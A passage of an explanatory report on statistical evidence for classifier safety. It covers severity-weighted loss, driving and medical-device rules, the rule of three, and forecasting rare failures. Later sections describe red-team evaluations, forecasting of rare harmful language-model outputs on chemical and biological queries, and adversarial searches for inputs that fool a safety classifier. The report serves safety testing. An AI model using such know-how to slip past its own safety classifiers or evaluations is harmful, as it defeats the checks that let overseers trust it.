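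They discuss building a measure of harm into the loss, so that the safest model is the one with the least expected harm. They note that this differs from the aviation standard ARP4754A, which considers the severity of a failure and its probability. They suggest that defining risk in terms of severity would make traditional requirements such as safety margins easier to express. This contrast is similar to the choice between minimizing expected cost and setting a limit.

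Comparing an error rate per case with a safety requirement also requires converting it to a rate per hour. In the white paper's example, a car meets one obstacle a minute in the city and one an hour in the countryside. If its detector fails on one obstacle in 1,000, the same as A's error rate, it fails about once every 17 hours in the city and once every 1,000 hours in the countryside. The same classifier could therefore meet an hourly limit in the countryside but exceed it in the city.

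The simplest way to add severity is to give dangerous cases more weight. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* defines safety risk as exposure multiplied by severity. The training data already reflect exposure, because common situations appear more often. Developers have to add severity themselves, either through weights in the loss or by including more copies of the severe cases. In the running example, this changes the total log loss as follows:

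| Weight of each dangerous case | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 513 | 1,102 |
| 8 | 563 | 549 | 1,138 |
| 20 | 1,393 | 610 | 1,199 |

B has a lower loss than A when dangerous cases get a weight above about 8, and C has a lower loss than A when the weight is above about 17. Preferring B or C to A is therefore compatible with minimizing loss, as long as the loss gives dangerous cases enough weight.

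*Risk-Calibrated Learning* weights each mistake by its severity. It multiplies the log loss by 20 when a model calls malignant tissue benign, by 5 when it calls benign tissue malignant, and by 1 when it confuses two benign types or two malignant types. On images of skin lesions, models trained with ordinary log loss called 39.1% of the malignant lesions benign. Giving rare classes more weight reduced this to 25.7%. Compared with focal loss, which emphasizes difficult cases, the severity weights cut the share of cancers missed by amounts ranging from 20% for breast tissue to 92% for prostate tissue.

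However, these weights distort the scores. With two classes and the same multipliers, a model that estimates a 1% chance that a case is dangerous minimizes its expected loss by reporting about 17%. That may be a good way to train a cautious classifier, but its scores are no longer probabilities. Anyone who wants to choose a threshold from the cost ratio has to recalibrate the scores first. Otherwise, the severity of a miss is counted twice, once in the scores and again in the threshold.

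### Current rules for cars and medical devices

In June 2026, the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026 as their effective date. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver. They must also have an audited process for managing safety, and monitor and report on how their vehicles perform on the road. The regulations do not specify whether to judge safety by expected cost or by a numerical limit on misses.

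Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that the draft relies on a safety case instead of a single performance threshold. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. A manufacturer could not choose between A and C by citing a number in the regulation. It would have to argue that the whole vehicle is at least as safe as a good driver, even with A's misses or C's needless braking.

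The rules also limit how far a manufacturer can treat driving as a low-stakes problem. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* notes that systems cannot rely on modifying themselves through real-time learning. A car that misses a pedestrian therefore cannot learn from the mistake on the road, so correction will take longer.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), addresses the AI components themselves. It describes properties that manufacturers can use to argue for "the absence of unreasonable risk", the same standard as in the UN rules. It covers undesired behavior of the whole vehicle, so a classifier's error matters because of what the car does as a result. ISO has listed the specification as due for revision since February 2026.

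The rules for medical devices are less settled. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025 but had not finalized it by October 2026. That month, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency had made it a priority for the following 12 months.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the paper's approach, in which risk depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be and how strongly the software directs the user or acts by itself. If regulators applied this approach to A, its ten misses would count for more in a system that sends patients home automatically than in one that only advises a doctor.

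## How much evidence a clean record on critical cases gives

The last premise of the argument against A is that a clean test record on critical cases will hold in use. This premise is the easiest for defenders of average loss to attack, because the clean records of B and C cover only 100 dangerous cases.

### What 100 cases without a miss rule out

Suppose a classifier misses a share *m* of all dangerous cases, and the test cases are independent random draws from the cases it will meet in use. The chance that it gets through *n* dangerous cases without a miss is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *m* is the miss rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

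(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, which is why statisticians call it the rule of three. For *n* = 100 the limit is 2.95%, so B and C may miss up to three in every hundred future dangerous cases.

| Dangerous cases without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1% |
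| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The last two rows match figures for safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026). In the running example, one case in 100 is dangerous, so a developer would have to draw about 300,000 cases at random to find 2,995 dangerous ones.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, but warns that the rule can make such effects look more common than they are. Because the rule gives an upper limit rather than an estimate, B's true miss rate may be far below 3%.

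A clean record on 100 dangerous cases is good evidence that a classifier's miss rate isn't high, but weak evidence that it is very low. A classifier that misses 1% of dangerous cases is 62 times as likely to produce this record as one that misses 5%, but one that misses 0.1% is only 2.5 times as likely to produce it as one that misses 1%.

### Is B really better than A?

The evidence that B misses fewer dangerous cases than A is much stronger than the evidence that B misses almost none. With ten misses in 100, A's miss rate has a 95% lower limit of 5.5%, well above B's upper limit of 3.0%. The two classifiers also scored the same cases, so a developer can compare them using only the ten on which they disagree. If each classifier were equally likely to be the one that errs, the chance that A would make all ten errors is one in 1,024.

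If the test had ten dangerous cases instead of 100, the same miss rates would produce one miss for A and none for B. That difference would be almost no evidence that B is safer, because the classifiers would disagree on only one case, and that case would have an even chance of favoring B if the two were equally good. The upper limit on B's miss rate would be 26%.

C is a better choice than A if a miss is more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm, assuming C never misses. If C misses 2.95% of dangerous cases and A misses 10%, that threshold rises to 28. If A's true miss rate is also only 5.5%, the lowest rate consistent with the evidence, the threshold is about 78. So a developer who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm can still prefer C, but one who thinks it is 25 times as bad needs a larger sample of dangerous cases to decide.

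To show with 95% confidence that a classifier misses at most one dangerous case in 100, a developer must test it on 299 dangerous cases without a miss. Many good classifiers would fail this test by chance. One that truly misses 0.5% of dangerous cases would pass only 22% of the time. Testing 473 cases and allowing one miss gives the same confidence and raises that classifier's chance of passing to 32%.

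### When test cases resemble each other

The calculation assumes that cases are independent, but real test sets often contain near-copies. If 100 dangerous scans came from ten patients, with ten scans each, a classifier that recognized one scan of a tumor would probably recognize the other nine. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of cases by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between cases within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 100 scans give about as much evidence as 53 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 3.0% to about 5.5%. Kaur notes that the correction is approximate.

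Repeated attempts at one task are not independent cases either. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares published safety results from several AI developers. One developer counted repeated runs of a single task, while another counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The paper also notes that a reported failure rate of 0% does not establish that there were no failures unless the report gives the number of trials and the rounding. Four failures in 1,000 trials, for example, would round to 0%.

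### Choosing the best of many classifiers

Developers rarely test just one classifier, and the more they test, the more likely one is to have a clean record by luck. Suppose 20 classifiers each truly miss 5% of dangerous cases, and the developer tests each on 50 such cases, with independent results. Each has a 0.95⁵⁰ = 7.7% chance of no misses. The chance that at least one has none is

1 − (1 − 0.077)²⁰ ≈ 80%.

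A developer who then picked the classifier with the clean record would have gained nothing, because all 20 are equally bad. That classifier would miss an average of 2.5 of the next 50 dangerous cases. If each classifier were tested on 100 dangerous cases instead of 50, the chance of at least one clean record would fall to 11%.

Choosing a classifier for its clean record also invalidates the usual upper limit on its miss rate. For one classifier chosen in advance, 50 cases without a miss give a limit of 5.8%. If the developer picked it from 20 because of its clean record, the limit has to hold for all 20, which raises it to 11.3%. This correction is cautious if the classifiers share the same 50 cases and tend to miss the same ones, because there are then fewer independent chances of a clean record by luck. A simpler solution is to set aside some dangerous cases, test only the chosen classifier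 on them, and apply the ordinary limit to that result.

Retesting causes a similar problem. If a developer keeps adding cases and stops at the first unbroken run of 50 catches, even a classifier that misses 5% will pass, after about 240 dangerous cases on average. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use a betting argument that remains valid however often the developer checks the results. A simple version for a miss rate of 1% works like this:

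1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. After each dangerous case that the classifier catches, multiply the stake by 1.01.
3. After each miss, multiply it by 0.01.
4. Stop when the stake reaches 20.

If the true miss rate is 1% or more, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence that the miss rate is below 1%. With no misses, this takes 302 cases, three more than a fixed-size test. After a single miss, the stake needs 463 more catches to recover. Li and colleagues average over bets of many sizes and starting times, which reduces the effect of early misses. The developer has to start again after retraining the classifier, because a different classifier made the earlier catches.

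### Log loss as an early warning

A good argument for average loss is that log loss, unlike a count of misses, penalizes correct predictions made by a narrow margin, so it can reveal a weakness before it causes an error.

Suppose two classifiers give dangerous cases log odds that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The first classifier's mean is 2, which corresponds to a score of 0.88, and the second's is 3, a score of 0.95. At a threshold of 0.5, the first misses 2.3% of dangerous cases and the second misses 0.13%. On a sample of 20 dangerous cases, they have the same number of misses about 62% of the time, usually zero, but the second has the lower average log loss about 99% of the time.

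Experiments with real classifiers provide some support. Skalak, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained about 2,000 models for each of 11 two-class problems and recalibrated them (*Classifier Loss Under Metric Uncertainty*, 2007). They chose the best model by one measure, then judged it by another on new data. When they had only 100 or 200 cases to choose with, log loss was the best measure to choose by, whichever of the nine measures, including accuracy, they used to judge the chosen model.

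The advantage shrank with more data, and by 500 cases AUC had caught up on average. For models judged by F-score, which combines the share of positive cases a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, log loss was the best guide only with small samples. With larger samples, choosing by F-score itself worked better. Skalak and colleagues also found that mixing well-calibrated and badly calibrated models made it harder to choose well. None of the nine measures counted misses alone, so the study supports log loss as a guide when data are scarce but does not test it on rare dangerous cases.

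*Signal and Noise* (2025) reports a similar benefit for language models from replacing accuracy and similar measures with the log loss of the right answer divided by the answer's length. On 90% of the benchmarks, comparisons of small models then better predicted how larger ones would compare. On 73% of the benchmarks, the change also reduced errors in predicting a large model's performance.

### Does loss on the critical cases solve the problem?

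The early warning comes from the scores on dangerous cases, so a developer can get it from the average loss on those cases alone, as in the example with two bell curves. But the method assumes that misses are the extreme end of a continuous range, so that a classifier with many misses also has many near misses.

A is different because it has no near misses. A test with 20 dangerous cases has about a 12% chance of including only cases A recognizes. A's loss on them would then be 0.001, compared with 0.051 for B, and the developer would choose A with more confidence than before. If the test includes even one case A misses, B has the lower loss on the dangerous cases, but counting misses would reveal A's weakness just as early.

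Log loss averaged over a single class is not a proper scoring rule, because exaggerating the scores lowers it. A classifier that gave every case a score of 0.999, harmless or not, would have a loss of only 0.001 on the dangerous ones.

Recalibration can make the loss on critical cases misleading in the other direction. Recalibrated C gives each dangerous case a score of one third, so its loss on those cases is 1.10, compared with 0.69 for recalibrated A. Yet C still catches all 100 at a suitable threshold, while A still misses ten. This loss is therefore most useful alongside the number of misses and the loss on harmless cases.

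### Who decides which cases are critical?

In the running example, every dangerous case is critical, and nobody disputes which cases those are. In practice, a developer who decides which cases are critical after seeing the results can produce a clean record. If A's developer decided that its ten misses were too ambiguous to count, A would have no misses in the remaining 90 cases and an upper limit of 3.3%, almost as good as B's. Kaur recommends publishing the categories of harm and the release criteria before the test, and having independent bodies keep the test cases. Independent evaluators would also reduce the conflict of interest developers have when they judge their own products.

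Even an honest list can be too coarse. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide driving conditions into situations by weather and time of day, and estimate an object detector's reliability in each. They tested a detector on 10,000 road images and counted how many of the people in them it found:

| Situation | People in the images | Found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
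| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 23% |

The overall figure hides the result in fog, because 22 people barely affect an average over 24,650. Herd and colleagues cite the fog result as a case where the developer needs more data, but it is already strong evidence of a weakness. If the detector really found 65% of people in fog, the chance of it finding five or fewer out of 22 would be about one in 18,000. The true chance is higher if several of the 22 were in the same image, since a detector that misses one person in a foggy image will probably miss others in it.

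The test contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it, so its observed success rate in that situation was 0%. *CUBICS* instead estimates the rate at 0.33, with an uncertainty of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real failure, which makes one success in three cases. The same precaution keeps recalibrated scores away from zero.

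The high uncertainty is more informative than the estimate, which depends mostly on the assumption behind the imaginary cases. A pessimistic starting expectation of 10% would give an estimate of 0.07, and an optimistic one of 90% would give 0.60. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, one miss in one case is compatible with any miss rate above 5%. This uncertainty is a reason to collect more images of trucks in fog, or to keep the car off foggy roads at night until more have been collected.

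Engineers choose how to divide the cases into situations, and each extra distinction leaves fewer cases in each situation. Three yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, wind and darkness, make eight situations. If B's 100 dangerous cases were spread evenly over them, each would have 12 or 13, and the upper limit on the miss rate in any one situation would be about 21%. Dividing the cases finely enough to reveal a weakness can leave too few in each situation to show that a classifier is safe in any of them.

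### Failures that nobody has listed

A list of critical cases can also omit a whole kind of danger. If that kind makes up 5% of all dangerous cases and B misses every one of them, B's true miss rate is at least 5%, no matter how many listed cases it catches.

Drawing dangerous cases at random from real use gives some protection against missing one kind entirely. A random sample of 100 has only a 0.6% chance of missing a kind that makes up 5% of dangerous cases, but a 37% chance of missing one that makes up 1%.

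Li and colleagues estimate the chance that the next case will show a kind of failure that testers have not seen before. Ecologists face a similar problem when they have recorded many animals and want to know the chance that the next will belong to a new species. If they are still finding new species, many more probably remain unrecorded.

The method was tested on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents. An AI model identified the failures, which were then grouped into 538 kinds. At first, about 15% of sessions would have shown a new kind of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish with 95% confidence that this share had fallen below 10%. When a cheaper automatic labeler did most of the labeling, the number of carefully checked labels fell to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943.

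The result depends on what counts as a failure and when two failures count as the same kind. Li and colleagues suggest that a developer could treat a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. Their limit also ignores how much harm a failure does. They acknowledge that no method based on sampling can set an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited damage. A low chance of seeing a new kind of failure is therefore not enough to justify release in a high-stakes setting.

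### When the conditions of use change

An upper limit on the miss rate applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose B misses every dangerous case of one kind and catches all the others. If that kind makes up 1% of dangerous cases at one hospital and 20% at another, B's miss rate will be 1% at the first and 20% at the second. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the test to real use, a clean test places no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

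A developer who knows how the mix of cases will change can give more weight to test cases that will become more common. Li and colleagues extend their method in this way, provided that the ratio between the new and old frequencies is known and not too large. Weighting cannot account for a kind of case that never appears in the test.

Test inputs can differ greatly from the inputs a system receives in use. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks for language models with about 9,000 real user queries. On two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the user queries. However, the queries represent ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what deliberate attackers write.

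### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

If failures are too rare to appear in a test, the worst near misses may still indicate how common they are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for this. A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same query, so each query has some probability *p* of producing a harmful answer, even if no harmful answer appears in the test. The method has four steps:

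1. Measure *p* for each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln(*p*)), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter when the model receives many more queries.

As a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have a *p* of at least 0.0001 and the riskiest 0.1% have a *p* of at least 0.001. Between these points, −ln(*p*) falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or by a quarter. A straight line means that it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in rarity:

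| Riskiest query in | *p* | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | test |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | test |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In tests of whether models would give dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimating the risk gives a developer false confidence. The method did this 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

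In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) proved that forecasts made by fitting a line to the highest few scores inherently tend to overestimate the worst case in typical conditions, which is the safer direction. But the forecast can be far too low if a rare kind of query with a high failure rate is missing from the test and appears in use.

In one experiment, an AI agent had to cross a small grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. The test set of about 100 layouts had about an 86% chance of containing none of these. The larger set, which represented real use, had about 2,000 layouts and about a 95% chance of containing at least one. Training the agent to fail more predictably reduced the squared error of the worst-case forecast by a factor of 14 and also reduced the agent's worst shortfall. But the training data included trap layouts,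 so the method helps more with rare dangers that the developer can already produce than with unknown ones.

Forecasts for A would have the same weakness. If a test contained only dangerous cases that A scores at 0.999, there would be no near misses to fit a line to, and the forecast would miss the other ten. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries resemble those in use, and they did not study what happens when conditions change.

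More recent work measures rare failures by directing the search toward them. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many partial answers and repeatedly shift effort to those that seem most likely to end in the rare outcome. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) divides a rare outcome into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, six steps that each have a probability of one in ten give a combined probability of one in a million, and each step is common enough to measure. The method is meant for probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, which are far too small to establish by counting misses.

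### Measuring how hard failures are to find

Redwood Research's project to filter injuries out of fan fiction provides an early example of a test record that could not distinguish between classifiers. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on examples that had fooled earlier versions, and compared four versions on about 100,000 ordinary pieces of text, of which 2,447 described an injury. Each version missed two or three of the 2,447.

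Those results put the miss rate of every version below about 0.3%, but they could not show which version was best. If two classifiers' true miss rates were 2 and 3 in 2,447, a developer would need about 96,000 dangerous cases per classifier for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Since about one text in 40 described an injury, finding that many would mean labeling almost four million texts for each classifier.

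Ziegler and colleagues also measured how long it took people to find a text that fooled the classifier:

| | Before the extra training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| With a software aid | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The time needed to find a mistake doubled while performance on ordinary text stayed the same, so the search detected an improvement that the ordinary test could not. It also showed the remaining risk, because a classifier that missed about one injury in 1,000 on ordinary text still failed within half an hour when someone searched for mistakes with the right software. These times depend on who is searching, and the project's own researchers found more serious failures than the people they hired.
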